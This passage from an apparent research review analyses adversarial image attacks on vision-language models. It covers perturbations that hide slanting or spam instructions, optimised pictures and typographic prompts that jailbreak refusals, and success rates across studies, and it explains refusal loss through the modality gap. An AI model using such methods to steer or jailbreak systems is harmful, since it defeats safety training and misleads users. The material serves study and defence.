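The relevance score of about 96% supports the central claim that a slanted answer can still address the question. It is only slightly below the 100% that LLaVA's answers about unaltered pictures scored on the same test in the earlier version.

An attack that did nothing at all would also score close to 100%, however. When only 5% of the answers are negative, nearly all the relevant answers are ordinary ones, and the relevance rate reveals little about the slanted few. The definition of a successful meta-instruction requires both properties in the same answer, but Zhang and colleagues report the two rates separately. If a share a of the answers has the slant and a share b is relevant, the share with both lies between these limits:

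$$\max(0,\; a+b-1) \;\le\; \text{both} \;\le\; \min(a,\, b)$$

When the attack on LLaVA targeted positive sentiment, 41% of the answers were positive and 96% were relevant, so at least 37% must have been both. That is good evidence that the attack works in this case. When it targeted negative sentiment, 5% of the answers were negative and 96% were relevant, so between 1% and 5% were both.

The researchers also checked whether the models still recognised the altered pictures. In the earlier version, they asked each model whether a picture's label described it. LLaVA agreed for 88% of the pictures with meta-instructions, compared with 100% of the unaltered pictures and 30% of the jailbreak images. Among the pictures with meta-instructions, agreement was lowest for those that carried spam or links, at 78%, so the perturbation does make the model somewhat worse at recognising the content. MiniGPT-4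 agreed for only 43% of the unaltered pictures, so its 46% for altered ones is hard to interpret.

Two automatic measures support the same conclusion, but more weakly. One compares the image encoder's vectors for the original and altered pictures by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. For LLaVA, the average was 0.33 for meta-instruction images and 0.31 for jailbreak images. Two unrelated pictures scored 0.26, and blurring, flipping or compressing a picture gave a score of 0.36. This range is so narrow that the measure hardly separates an image that preserves the content from one that doesn't.

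The other measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the brightness, contrast and structure of the pixels. Meta-instruction images scored 0.34 and jailbreak images 0.19, compared with 0.43 for the harmless edits. But the harmless edits are a lenient baseline, because flipping a picture moves nearly every detail, which lowers its SSIM without changing what it shows.

None of these tests involved people. Zhang and colleagues leave to future work whether users find the slanted answers plausible or persuasive, and whether some slants are more convincing than others.

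### Smaller perturbations

All the results so far allowed changes of up to 32/255 per colour value. The researchers tried tighter limits only for sentiment and only on MiniGPT-4. In the earlier version, the figures were:

| Perturbation limit | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered picture | 23% | 11% | 66% |
| L2 norm of 6 | 41% | 22% | 77% |
| 16/255 per colour value | 51% | 29% | 56% |
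| 32/255 per colour value | 62% | 34% | 70% |

An L2 norm of 6 is a much tighter limit than 16/255. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224-by-224 picture by 16/255 gives an L2 norm of about 24. Under the tighter limit, the attack is harder to see but weaker. It increases positive answers by 18 points over the baseline, compared with 39 points at 32/255.

The exact size of the loss is uncertain. In the revised version, MiniGPT-4 without an attack gives positive answers 8% of the time in the comparison of perturbation sizes but 18% elsewhere, so a ten-point difference in that comparison may not be meaningful.

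### Does the picture restore a suppressed ability?

Invisible noise in an image makes LLaVA answer in Spanish more often than an explicit request does, which is odd because its language model can evidently write Spanish. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that training on image descriptions suppressed some of the language model's ability to follow instructions, and that the altered image restores it by acting as a soft prompt. In one of their examples, MiniGPT-4 refuses a written request to talk like a fictional character but complies when the instruction is hidden in the image.

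They did not test the conjecture, and their results give mixed evidence for it. MiniGPT-4 followed written instructions to answer in Spanish 84% of the time and in French 74% of the time in the earlier version, while LLaVA managed 2% for each. MiniGPT-4's developers kept its language model fixed and trained only the layer that connects it to the image encoder. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA's language model further on conversations about pictures. LLaVA's lower scores are what we would expect if that kind of training suppresses the ability to follow instructions. But the two systems also contain different language models, so the difference in training may not explain the gap.

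The spam results are harder to explain with this conjecture. MiniGPT-4 almost never added the advertisement or the link when asked in text (2% and 4%), but hidden instructions raised these rates to 56% and 30%. Visual training left MiniGPT-4's language model unchanged, so it can't have damaged that model. At most, the visual tokens could be making the model more likely to simply describe the image and less likely to follow other instructions.

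A simpler explanation is that the comparison was uneven. The written instruction was a short request without examples, while the perturbation was optimized directly to make the words of 40 example answers more probable. This optimization can make a model answer in Spanish even if it doesn't usually switch languages on request, as long as it can write Spanish. The advertisement should be especially easy to teach this way, because every training answer ends with the same sentence.

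An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same written instruction to the text-only language model that LLaVA was built from, and to LLaVA with and without a picture. If only LLaVA ignored the instruction, visual training would be the likely cause. If the text-only model also ignored it, there would have been no ability to restore. Adding some of the 40 example answers to the written instruction would make the comparison with the picture fairer.

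### Why did VLMGuard's authors find much higher success?

To test their detector, VLMGuard, Du and colleagues made meta-instruction images from the pictures, questions and answers that Zhang and colleagues had released with the earlier version. They computed new perturbations for LLaVA-1.6 with 7 billion parameters, also at 32/255. They checked the outputs by hand and counted between 91% and 99% as successes.

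They grouped the twelve meta-objectives into five categories, which makes the results look stronger than they are. Each of three categories includes a property that the model shows anyway, such as answering in English. Averaging Zhang and colleagues' earlier LLaVA figures in the same way, with equal weight for each objective, gives a fairer comparison:

| Category | No attack (Zhang and colleagues) | Hidden instruction (Zhang and colleagues) | Hidden instruction (Du and colleagues) |
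|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 33% | 63% | 99% |
| Politics | 0% | 27% | 93% |
| Formality | 50% | 77% | 91% |
| Spam and links | 0% | 79% | 98% |
| Sentiment | 33% | 58% | 96% |

By this count, an unaltered image would score 50% for formality. Du and colleagues give no results for unaltered ones, so we can't tell from their table how much of each figure is due to the attack.

Grouping explains only part of the gap. Even if every English-language target succeeded, a 99% average for language would require about 98% success in Spanish and French, where Zhang and colleagues reported 34% and 54%. For formality, the informal objective would need at least 82% success, compared with 54% in the earlier study.

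The attack itself may have been stronger. Du and colleagues ran a longer search on a newer model that takes in larger pictures, which gives an attacker more colour values to adjust. They also told LLaVA to answer as concisely as possible. This could have helped or hurt the attack, because a short answer leaves less room for the slant to fade after the first words but also less room for it to appear at all.

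The studies also judged answers differently. Zhang and colleagues scored sentiment with a classifier trained on tweets, which may label a mildly cheerful description of a picture as neutral. A person who knows the answer is supposed to be positive may well accept it. Du and colleagues checked answers manually, but they describe no criteria and don't say whether the checkers knew the intended slant. The gap is widest for politics, where bias is also hardest to judge, which suggests that the difference in judging explains a good part of it. It can explain very little of the gap for language, since anyone can tell whether an answer is in Spanish.

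The attack on LLaVA-1.6 therefore does seem more effective, at least for language and spam. The figures for politics and sentiment are much less certain. Settling them would require a single judge to score both sets of answers, along with answers about unaltered pictures.

### Phi-3

Du and colleagues also made meta-instruction images for Phi-3-Vision and used them to test detectors. Their table of success rates covers only LLaVA, so it is unclear how often those images changed Phi-3's answers.

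Images can also force Phi-3 to output fixed sentences. *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this worked in 78% to 96% of cases, depending on the user's prompt. Four of the five results for Phi-3 are identical to those for another model, DeepSeek-VL, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

The same researchers also made Phi-3 perform a different task from the one the user had requested, such as captioning a picture instead of classifying it. GPT-4o judged the attack successful in 87% to 98% of cases. Replies to unaltered pictures already met the same criterion in 35% to 81% of cases, because a reply to one task often resembles a reply to another. In the task with the highest baseline, the attack added only about 16 percentage points.

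Neither result is a success rate for meta-instructions, because the answers don't address the user's question. But both make it unlikely that Phi-3 is immune, because they show that its visual tokens influence its output enough for an attacker to exploit.

### Later work on steering answers

*Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a single altered picture could force the same fixed reply to questions unrelated to the picture in 66% to 96% of cases on three open models, compared with at most 24% for earlier methods.

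Images made with ordinary projected gradient descent, an earlier method, succeeded against LLaVA-1.5 69% of the time on the question they were made for, 52% on rewordings of it and 24% on unrelated questions. Success on one known question is therefore a poor predictor of success on the questions users actually ask, so Zhang and colleagues were right to test on questions they had held back.

Lan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Phi*, came closer to meta-instructions, because their altered pictures changed a model's opinions about what the pictures showed. (The title is short for "preference hijacking" and has no connection with Microsoft's Phi-3.) For a picture of a city, they wanted critical remarks in place of the usual praise. They measured how often the model chose a critical answer over a favourable one, and had GPT-4o score its free answers from 1 to 5, with 5 for a detailed answer in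 line with the attacker's aim. The scores are in brackets:

| Model | Unaltered picture | Written system prompt | Altered picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18.5% (1.06) | 31.5% (1.02) | 74.1% (4.00) |
| Llama-3.2 | 1.9% (1.00) | 50.0% (1.48) | 100% (3.77) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3.7% (1.03) | not tested | 66.7% (3.52) |

A system prompt is a written instruction that a chatbot's operator places before the conversation. On the city picture, it worked much less well than the altered image, and Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern for Spanish and spam. But for a portrait, the system prompt led Llama-3.2 to choose the critical answer 83% of the time, compared with only 50% for the altered image.

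These effects are far larger than the 5% that Zhang and colleagues measured for negative sentiment on LLaVA. The questions are probably one reason. Lan and colleagues asked, for example, what the picture suggested about city life, which invites an opinion. A question about what is in a picture leaves much less room for a negative answer that is still relevant. The scoring also differs, since GPT-4o scored answers using examples of wanted and unwanted ones and gave extra credit for detail. Each result comes from one picture and at most 55 test questions, so the percentages could change considerably with other pictures.

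These tests limited the perturbation to 16/255, half of what Zhang and colleagues allowed. Lowering the limit to 8/255 reduced the score for the city picture on LLaVA-1.5 from 4.00 to 2.22, so here too the effect depended on how much the attacker could change the image.

Altered pictures also affected answers to questions that had nothing to do with the image. They raised the share of LLaVA-1.5's answers that favoured seeking wealth from 46% to 89%, and the share that favoured seeking power from 56% to 97.5%. Lan and colleagues also found that one alteration could work on pictures it wasn't made for. On new landscapes, the average score for critical answers from LLaVA-1.5 rose from 1.10 to as much as 4.25. An attacker would then not need the separate search for every picture that Zhang and colleagues' method requires. All of these tests covered single questions and answers, and Lan and colleagues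 leave open whether the influence grows or fades over a longer conversation.

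## How do images and text jailbreak a model trained to refuse?

An altered picture can also make a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse, which a meta-instruction does not do. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023 with a picture they had optimised to make 66 hateful sentences more likely. The picture also made MiniGPT-4 comply more often with requests for disinformation or help with violent crime, although the sentences were about neither.

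### One picture for many requests

The sentences insulted a gender, a race and humanity as a whole. If y₁ to y_m are the sentences, the attacker looks for the picture

$$x_{adv} = \arg\min_{x \in \mathcal{B}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(y_i \mid x)$$

Here p(y_i | x) is the probability that the model writes sentence y_i when it receives only the picture x. The set 𝓑 contains the pictures the attacker may use. In some runs it contained every possible picture, and in others only those within a perturbation limit of a photograph of a panda. Unlike the search for a meta-instruction, this search doesn't include users' questions. Once the picture is finished, the attacker types a harmful request after it.

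The formula doesn't reward obedience, so it isn't obvious why the picture should help with other requests. Qi and colleagues took the idea from prompt tuning, where a model can generalise from a few examples. Here the 66 sentences are examples of how the model would write without its restraints, and the picture is meant to push it towards writing that way in general. The experiments confirm that the effect spreads to other requests, but they don't test whether this kind of generalisation is the reason.

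The main test used 40 harmful instructions in four categories. The researchers drew 10 answers to each from MiniGPT-4, read them all, and counted an answer as a success if it contained the harmful content requested:

| Added to the request | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence or crime | Malice towards humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Altered picture, 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
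| Altered picture, 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Altered picture, 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| Altered picture, no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Optimised text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The second and third columns matter most because the 66 sentences contained insults and hostility to humanity but no disinformation or criminal advice. The identity attacks also targeted groups that the sentences did not name, including religious minorities and disabled people.

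The last column, malice towards humanity, is the weakest evidence. The percentages match a split of the 40 instructions into 13, 9, 15 and 3, so each figure in that column rests on only 30 answers to three instructions. The success rate over all 400 answers for each image is more reliable. It was 40% with the ordinary picture, 67% with changes limited to 16/255, 78% at 32/255 and 82% with no limit. Most of the gain therefore came from changes small enough that the panda was still recognisable.

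A second test used 1,225 opening passages from a public collection, chosen because models tend to continue them in toxic language. Perspective, an automatic scorer, rated each continuation for six toxic attributes, and the researchers counted it as toxic if any score exceeded 0.5. The share of toxic continuations rose from 34.8% to 67.2% with the picture made at 64/255. With Detoxify, another scorer, the share rose from 29.1% to 61.4%. Cleaning such pictures with an image-generating model removed much of the effect.

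The same picture raised the share of continuations that attacked someone's identity from 2.7% to 15.9%, but raised the share of sexually explicit ones only from 12.2% to 16.9%. The increase was largest for the kind of language the picture had been optimised to produce.

### How well was MiniGPT-4 aligned?

With an ordinary picture of a panda, MiniGPT-4 already gave the harmful content in 40% of answers overall and in half of those about violence or crime, so these can't be attributed to an attack. The adversarial picture with no limit on distortion raised the overall rate by 42 points, about 70% of the possible 60-point increase. That is still a large effect, but the model refused harmful requests only some of the time even without an attack.

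In *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) replicated both the attack's success and the weak refusals behind the high starting rate. They put the same 40 instructions to MiniGPT-4 and collected five answers to each. Pooled in the same way, their results are 46% without an attack and 81.5% with a picture made by Qi and colleagues' method.

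MiniGPT-4 used Vicuna here, while the LLaVA that Qi and colleagues tested used Llama-2-13B-Chat, which had more thorough safety training. Without an attack, only 9.2% of LLaVA's continuations were toxic, about a quarter of MiniGPT-4's rate. A picture optimised for LLaVA raised this to 52.3%. The rise was larger than MiniGPT-4's (43 points against 32), so the attack doesn't depend on weak safety training. LLaVA's better training still left it less toxic than MiniGPT-4 under attack, but most of its advantage disappeared.

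The LLaVA figures measure toxic language, but a model can continue a toxic passage with more toxic text and still refuse to explain how to commit a crime. Bailey and colleagues measured compliance in their jailbreak experiments. On a LLaVA with the same language model, compliance rose from 4% to as much as 92%.

### The same target with text

People were jailbreaking ChatGPT with text alone before anyone published an attack on LLaVA. They used persuasive prompts, such as invented scenarios in which a harmful answer seemed legitimate. Optimised text, by contrast, is found by a search and need not mean anything to a person.

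Qi and colleagues also tested a text attack matched to their adversarial image. It took about 12 times as much computation as the image attack and was less effective. Its pooled success rate was 45.5%, only slightly above the 40% for an ordinary image, though it clearly helped with identity attacks and disinformation.

For violence or crime, the adversarial text lowered the success rate from 50.1% without an attack to 24.0%. Qi and colleagues don't explain the drop. The text, a string of unrelated tokens, may have distracted the model from the request that followed, in which case the lower rate reflects confusion more than safety.

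The gap was much smaller on the toxicity test, where the optimised text led to toxic continuations 54.8% of the time and the picture made at 16/255 did so 53.6% of the time. Continuing a passage depends less on understanding an instruction, which fits the idea that the text attack interfered with the requests.

Qi and colleagues cautioned that better text searches could narrow the gap between text and image attacks. Their caution was justified, since Bailey and colleagues later jailbroke LLaVA with text almost as effectively as with images.

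### Why an aligned model need not be robust

Safety training teaches a model to behave well on the inputs in its training data and on others like them. An attacker searches for the input that makes the model behave worst. Carlini and colleagues called good behaviour under such a search "adversarial alignment" and asked whether aligned models have it. A model could refuse almost every harmful request that people actually type and still fail, because the attacker needs only one input that works.

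Their text experiments initially suggested that safety training was a strong defence. The better of their two search methods succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, which had safety training. Among models without safety training, it succeeded 61% of the time on LLaMA, which the researchers describe as trained to chat, and 84% on GPT-2, which was not trained to chat.

But the brute-force comparison on GPT-2 had shown that the method was too weak to establish that Vicuna was robust. The attacks with images showed that VLMs were not robust, since every attempt succeeded on LLaVA, two versions of MiniGPT-4 and LLaMA Adapter.

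The changes to the pictures were also small. Their average L2 norm was 0.86 for LLaVA, 2.5 to 2.7 for MiniGPT-4 and 3.9 for LLaMA Adapter. Carlini and colleagues describe LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the others, but these averages differ by a factor of three to four and a half. Models with similar designs differed a good deal in how easy they were to attack, and the researchers did not determine why.

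These results also matter for text-only language models. A successful image attack proves that some input vectors make an aligned model write harmful text, so the training has made this output unlikely on ordinary inputs without removing the model's ability to produce it. The image attacks don't establish whether a string of real words could have the same effect, but the later success of optimised text suggests that it could.

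Their attack targeted only the first words of the reply, because they found that a model that starts a harmful reply usually continues it. The attack's success is therefore only a partial measure of harm. In one test, the model at first refused to explain how to get away with murder, but complied when given an altered picture. The advice was poor, and the researchers thought the model was probably not competent enough to give better. The same failure could be dangerous in a stronger model, even if it does little damage in a weak one.

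### Attacking with a picture and text together

A jailbroken model can give a toxic reply that doesn't help the attacker. Wang, Ji and colleagues found that images made with Qi and colleagues' method weakened MiniGPT-4's ability to follow instructions. In one example, a user asked for a computer virus, and the model responded with a hateful tirade that described humans as carriers of the virus, instead of writing malicious software.

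They also optimised a picture to make the model agree to requests, but this failed in a different way. When asked for a message encouraging self-harm, the model began as if it would comply, then wrote a sympathetic message urging the reader to seek help. Starting with agreement makes a harmful answer more likely but does not guarantee one.

Their own attack pursued both aims, toxicity and agreement, and combined an optimised picture with an optimised string of text. They tested it on 100 harmful requests that they had held back, and on Qi and colleagues' 40 instructions. The second column below pools the four categories:

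| Attack on MiniGPT-4 | 100 held-back requests | Qi and colleagues' 40 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 46% |
| Optimised text | 50% | 51.5% |
| Picture optimised for hateful sentences | 64% | 81.5% |
| Picture optimised for agreement | 83% | 68% |
| Picture and text together | 96% | 90.5% |

The combined attack did best on both sets, but which of the two single-picture attacks did better depended on the test. The picture optimised for agreement had an advantage on the 100 requests, because the researchers had optimised it on other requests from the same collection. On the 40 instructions, the picture optimised for hateful sentences did better in all four categories. An attack's success rate thus depends partly on how closely the test resembles the examples used to create the attack.

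A picture optimised for both aims, with no added text, reached 89% on the held-back requests. Adding the text raised this to 96%, a modest difference for a sample of 100 requests.

The gain from combining a picture with text isn't explained by the attacker controlling more tokens either. The researchers tried replacing the text with a second optimised picture. It took up more tokens than the text, but the pooled rate on the 40 instructions fell to 73.5%. With two pictures, the model tended to agree and then either repeat its agreement or stop. The researchers suspect that the pictures drowned out the request, and that the model handled two images badly because it had mostly trained on one at a time. The combination of picture and text works poorly on other models.

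### Requests that the model reads

All the optimised attacks above need the model's weights. An attacker can do without them by putting the harmful request into the picture as readable words and typing only harmless text. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023), in *FigStep*, tested this on six open models with 500 harmful questions. They read the answers by hand and counted a question as a success if any of five attempts produced a prohibited answer:

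| Model | Question typed normally | Request in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 57.4% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 45.4% | 88.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2-Chat | 23.8% | 82.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna, 7 billion | 50.6% | 68.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna, 13 billion | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| CogVLM | 8.2% | 87.0% |
| Average | 44.8% | 82.5% |

As in Qi and colleagues' test, the rates without an attack are high. Given five tries, LLaVA-1.5 answered about half the questions when they were typed as plain text. MiniGPT-4 with the larger Vicuna already refused so few that the picture added less than two percentage points. The three versions of MiniGPT-4 differ mainly in their language models, and their starting rates range from 23.8% to 83.4%, so a VLM's refusals depend heavily on its language model.

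Some of the 500 questions are also harmful only in a loose sense, since three of the ten topics concern professional advice. MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2-Chat answered 67% of the questions on those three topics when they were typed, but only 5% of those on the other seven, which include illegal activity and hate speech. With the picture, it answered 77% of the questions on those seven topics. This is the clearest result in the study, because the model had almost always refused these questions when they were typed.

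To check that the picture made the difference, Gong and colleagues typed the same words that had appeared in it. On a set of 50 questions, the attack on the larger LLaVA-1.5 succeeded 60% of the time with typed words and 92% with the picture. For MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2-Chat, the figures were 30% and 90%. But moving words into a picture was not enough by itself, since two simpler versions of the attack succeeded on LLaVA at most 4% of the time.

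They also compared it with other attacks on 150 questions that MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2-Chat had refused every time. Their pictures succeeded on 69% of these on average, while five text-only attacks averaged between 0% and 43%. A picture made by Qi and colleagues' method, which targets a set of sentences rather than answers to particular questions, averaged 15%.

### Does better reading make a model less safe?

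Gong and colleagues' success with LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 is surprising, because LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 couldn't read even plain words in Zhang and colleagues' tests. *Seeing the Threat* (2025) suggests how both results could be right. LLaVA couldn't transcribe the words in the test pictures accurately, but picked up some of their general meaning.

An injected instruction like those Zhang and colleagues tried also has to compete with the user's own question, whereas in Gong and colleagues' attack the typed text directs the model to the picture, so text and picture work together. The two groups may also have tested different versions of LLaVA, which could matter because LLaVA-1.5 takes in larger pictures than the first LLaVA.

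A model can look safe because it misunderstands its input. CogVLM had the lowest starting rate in Gong and colleagues' test, but it rarely refused. It often failed to understand typed questions and replied that the image contained no such information. *MM-SafetyBench* (2023), a test of jailbreaks that use pictures, describes the same problem in other models, which seemed robust because they misread the picture or gave an answer unrelated to the question.

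As models learned to read text in images, attackers gained another way to jailbreak them. *MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 models on a wide range of risks. It turned text jailbreaks into images resembling screenshots and found that they succeeded more often on models that read text better. GPT-4V and Claude 3 were more resistant, which the paper attributes to safety guardrails and alignment work.

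*Seeing the Threat* concludes the opposite, that reading ability strengthens resistance, because two models that transcribed the pictures accurately resisted the attack better than LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision. Both patterns are plausible, since a model that can read a harmful request can carry it out but can also recognise it as something to refuse. Which one happens probably depends on the model's safety training, and a comparison of four models can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of reading ability.

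### A single picture against Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.5

Optimised pictures also work on models that refuse nearly everything to begin with. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, optimised one picture per model so that the model would begin its reply with agreement, whatever the question. One version aimed at a single fixed opening, and another at a variety of openings. These are the shares of replies judged unsafe on a public set of harmful requests covering 23 kinds of risk:

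| Attack | Phi-3.5-Vision | LLaVA-1.5 | Llama 3.2 Vision | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 18.5% | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Agreement written into the start of the reply | 40.1% | 45.3% | 14.7% | 16.0% |
| Optimised text | 26.6% | 33.2% | 23.7% | 40.1% |
| Picture, one opening | 20.5% | 43.2% | 48.3% | 48.3% |
| Picture, varied openings | 93.4% | 87.3% | 65.0% | 72.9% |

Phi-3.5-Vision has the lowest rate without an attack and the highest with the most effective picture. Microsoft had included pictures in its safety training, so it is a harder test for the attack than MiniGPT-4 or LLaVA. The training evidently worked when there was no attack but gave little protection against a picture optimised to defeat it.

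Rahmatullaev and colleagues say their attack beats existing methods, but on these two models only the version with varied openings does. The picture with one opening did worse on both than writing agreement into the start of the model's reply. Writing in the agreement takes no optimisation, but it requires control over the reply, which an ordinary chatbot user doesn't have. The researchers think varied openings keep the picture from fitting one phrase too closely. Bailey and colleagues had suspected something similar when their most heavily optimised pictures produced agreement but no answer.

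The exact rates in the table are less certain than they appear. The judge was Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It was given each reply without the request, so it could recognise dangerous content but not whether the reply answered the question. The researchers compared it with a more elaborate jury procedure on the benchmark's own attack. Llama Guard classified 16.1% of Phi-3.5-Vision's replies as unsafe, while the jury classified 3.8% as unsafe. It erred in the other direction for LLaVA-1.5, with 28.9% against the jury's 38.4%.

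Llama Guard may therefore have overstated the attack's success on Phi and understated it on LLaVA. The same judge measured both rates on Phi, and the rise from 1.9% to 93.4% is so large that the attack almost certainly works. But the table is weak evidence that Phi is easier to jailbreak than LLaVA.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Tests on newer models mostly leave out optimised pictures because many developers keep their models' weights private. In *MMJailBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead varied ordinary features of a jailbreak one at a time. They combined 272 harmful aims with six styles of wording, five kinds of accompanying picture, and two ways of giving the request (typed or written in an image), for a total of 16,320 tests on each of 16 models. GPT-5 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a success.

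The average rate ranged from 2.2% for GPT-5 to 78.4% for GLM-4.6V. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 9.0%, Gemini 3 Flash 30.5%, and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, a later member of the LLaVA family, 40.6%. General ability doesn't explain the order, since the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B had a rate of 19.8%, while Qwen3-VL-Plus, offered as a service, had a rate of 62.0%.

Other evidence suggests that GPT-5's lead is real, although its also being the judge could have biased the result. *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (2026) reports that GPT-5 refused nearly all unsafe requests in a test with text in images and still answered the safe ones well. In the same test, LLaVA-1.5 and its successor LLaVA-NeXT recognised only a small share of unsafe requests. Qwen3-VL-8B again did well for an open model and came close to the smaller commercial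 models.

Wording affected the success rate most in *MMJailBench*, with a gap of more than 40 percentage points between the most and least effective wording styles for the same harmful aims. Pictures had a smaller effect. The success rate was 34.8% with no picture, between 43% and 48% with a picture relevant to the request, and at most 37% with a blank image, random noise or a nature photograph. A picture's effect therefore depends on what it shows, and most of the successes would probably have happened without a picture.

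Writing the request in the image, as Gong and colleagues had done, was on average less effective than typing it, at 40.6% against 50.7%. Misreading explains only a little of this. The researchers also calculated the rate among requests that the model had understood:

$$\text{conditional rate} = \frac{N_{success}}{N - N_{mismatch}}$$

N is the number of answers, and N_mismatch is the number in which the model misread or misunderstood the request. This adjustment raises the rate for requests written in images to only 42.3%, compared with 50.9% for typed requests. These are averages, and the effect varied widely by model. Switching between typed requests and requests written in images shifted the rate by 50 points for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and by less than one point for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

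*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that safety training on text does not fully cover harmful intent shown visually. With five attempts per task, one visual attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 40.9% of harmful tasks, compared with 10.7% for its text equivalent. With a single attempt, the rates were 15.1% and 4.4%.

Visual attacks don't always succeed more often than text attacks. Across the six models and all the attacks in the study, the visual version did better than its text counterpart in 11 of 23 comparisons. On GPT-5.2, the same attack succeeded 8.2% of the time in visual form and 5.7% in text, a difference of only a few tasks. The training gap is clear for some models and some kinds of request, but text that disguises its purpose gets past safety training about as often as images do.

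Azulay and colleagues also repeated older attacks on the same models. Gong and colleagues' method, which had an average success rate of 82.5% on the open models of 2023, averaged 22% on these models, including 3.8% on GPT-5.2 and 49.1% on the larger of two Qwen3-VL models. The studies used different questions and judging methods, so the size of the fall is approximate, but several developers have clearly made progress against this attack.

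A panel of three AI judges sorted the answers into refusals, misunderstandings, partial compliance and full compliance. Many of the failed visual attacks ended in misunderstanding. Azulay and colleagues point out that these models may have failed to understand the picture. If so, the same attacks could become more effective as models get better at interpreting pictures.

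## Why does safety training weaken when a model is given images?

Models comply with more harmful requests when images are involved, and misreading the images can't explain this because it usually leads to a useless answer. *MMAligner* (2026) compared how often models refused harmful requests with and without images. Adding images lowered Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate from about 80% to below 50%, and LLaVA refused fewer than 5% of the requests with images. When the models didn't refuse, 83% to 98% of their answers engaged with the harmful aim, and at most 16% were off topic. The models therefore mostly understood what the user wanted, though this doesn't show that they recognized it as harmful.

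There are five main explanations, and all of them could be partly right. They imply different ways to restore refusals, so trying these fixes also tests the explanations.

### The modality gap

At each layer, a language model computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token. After safety training, the hidden states for harmful and harmless requests form fairly distinct groups, and refusals depend on this separation. If all the safety training used text, it covered only the kinds of vectors that text produces. Image vectors lie in a different region (the modality gap). One possible explanation is that an image moves the hidden states away from the region that safety training covered, which makes harmful and harmless requests harder to distinguish.

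Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *VLM-GUARD* that LLaVA-1.5 complied with 15% of 100 harmful instructions given as text, and with 34% when a blank picture came with them. (VLM-GUARD is a method of steering a model's hidden states, and is unrelated to the detector VLMGuard.) In a plot of the hidden states, harmful and harmless requests were largely separate without the picture and overlapped with it. The plot shows only two dimensions out of 4,096, so the groups may still have been distinct in others.

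Their method finds the directions in which harmful and harmless requests differ most in the text-only language model. When a request looks harmful along these directions, the method pushes the model's hidden states further that way. This lowered the attack success rate with a blank picture from 34% to 6%. But it also lowered the rate for text alone from 15% to 4%, where there was no modality gap to repair. Pushing a model towards refusal can reduce successful attacks whatever caused the failure, so these results are weak evidence about the cause.

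Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, designed a better test. They first calculated a refusal direction r, the average hidden state for harmful text requests that the model refused minus the average for those it answered. They then calculated the average shift, g_raw, between text requests and versions of the same requests that used other media, such as images or sound. Finally, they removed any part of this shift that lay along r, and subtracted the rest from the model's hidden states h:

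$$g = g_{raw} - \frac{g_{raw} \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}\, r, \qquad h' = h - \lambda g$$

The number λ sets the strength of the correction. Because g is perpendicular to r, subtracting g doesn't directly push the model towards refusal. If refusals return anyway, the shift must have been suppressing them.

They did return, at least in part. After the correction, the hidden states for harmful requests moved towards refusal in later layers, while those for harmless requests barely moved. Guo and colleagues then built an adaptive version that corrects more strongly when it detects this movement. These are the attack success rates before and after:

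| Model | Requests given through images | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 82.1% → 17.1% | 76.8% → 14.2% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 86.4% → 30.6% | 69.8% → 65.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 83.8% → 48.5% | 58.1% → 36.3% |

The requests in the first column were different examples from the same collection that the researchers used to estimate the shift. MM-SafetyBench is a more independent test, and the correction hardly helped MiniCPM-o-4.5 there. These results are still the best evidence that the modality gap causes some of the failures. It probably doesn't cause all of them, since nearly half of the image requests still succeeded on Qwen3-Omni. The correction can't simply be made stronger, because too much of it damaged the models' general abilities.

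Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, tried to prevent the gap from forming. While training LLaVA-1.5's projector, they added a penalty for the average squared distance between the vectors of a picture and those of its text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{sim} = \frac{1}{mn} \sum_{a=1}^{m} \sum_{b=1}^{n} \lVert v_a - t_b \rVert^2$$

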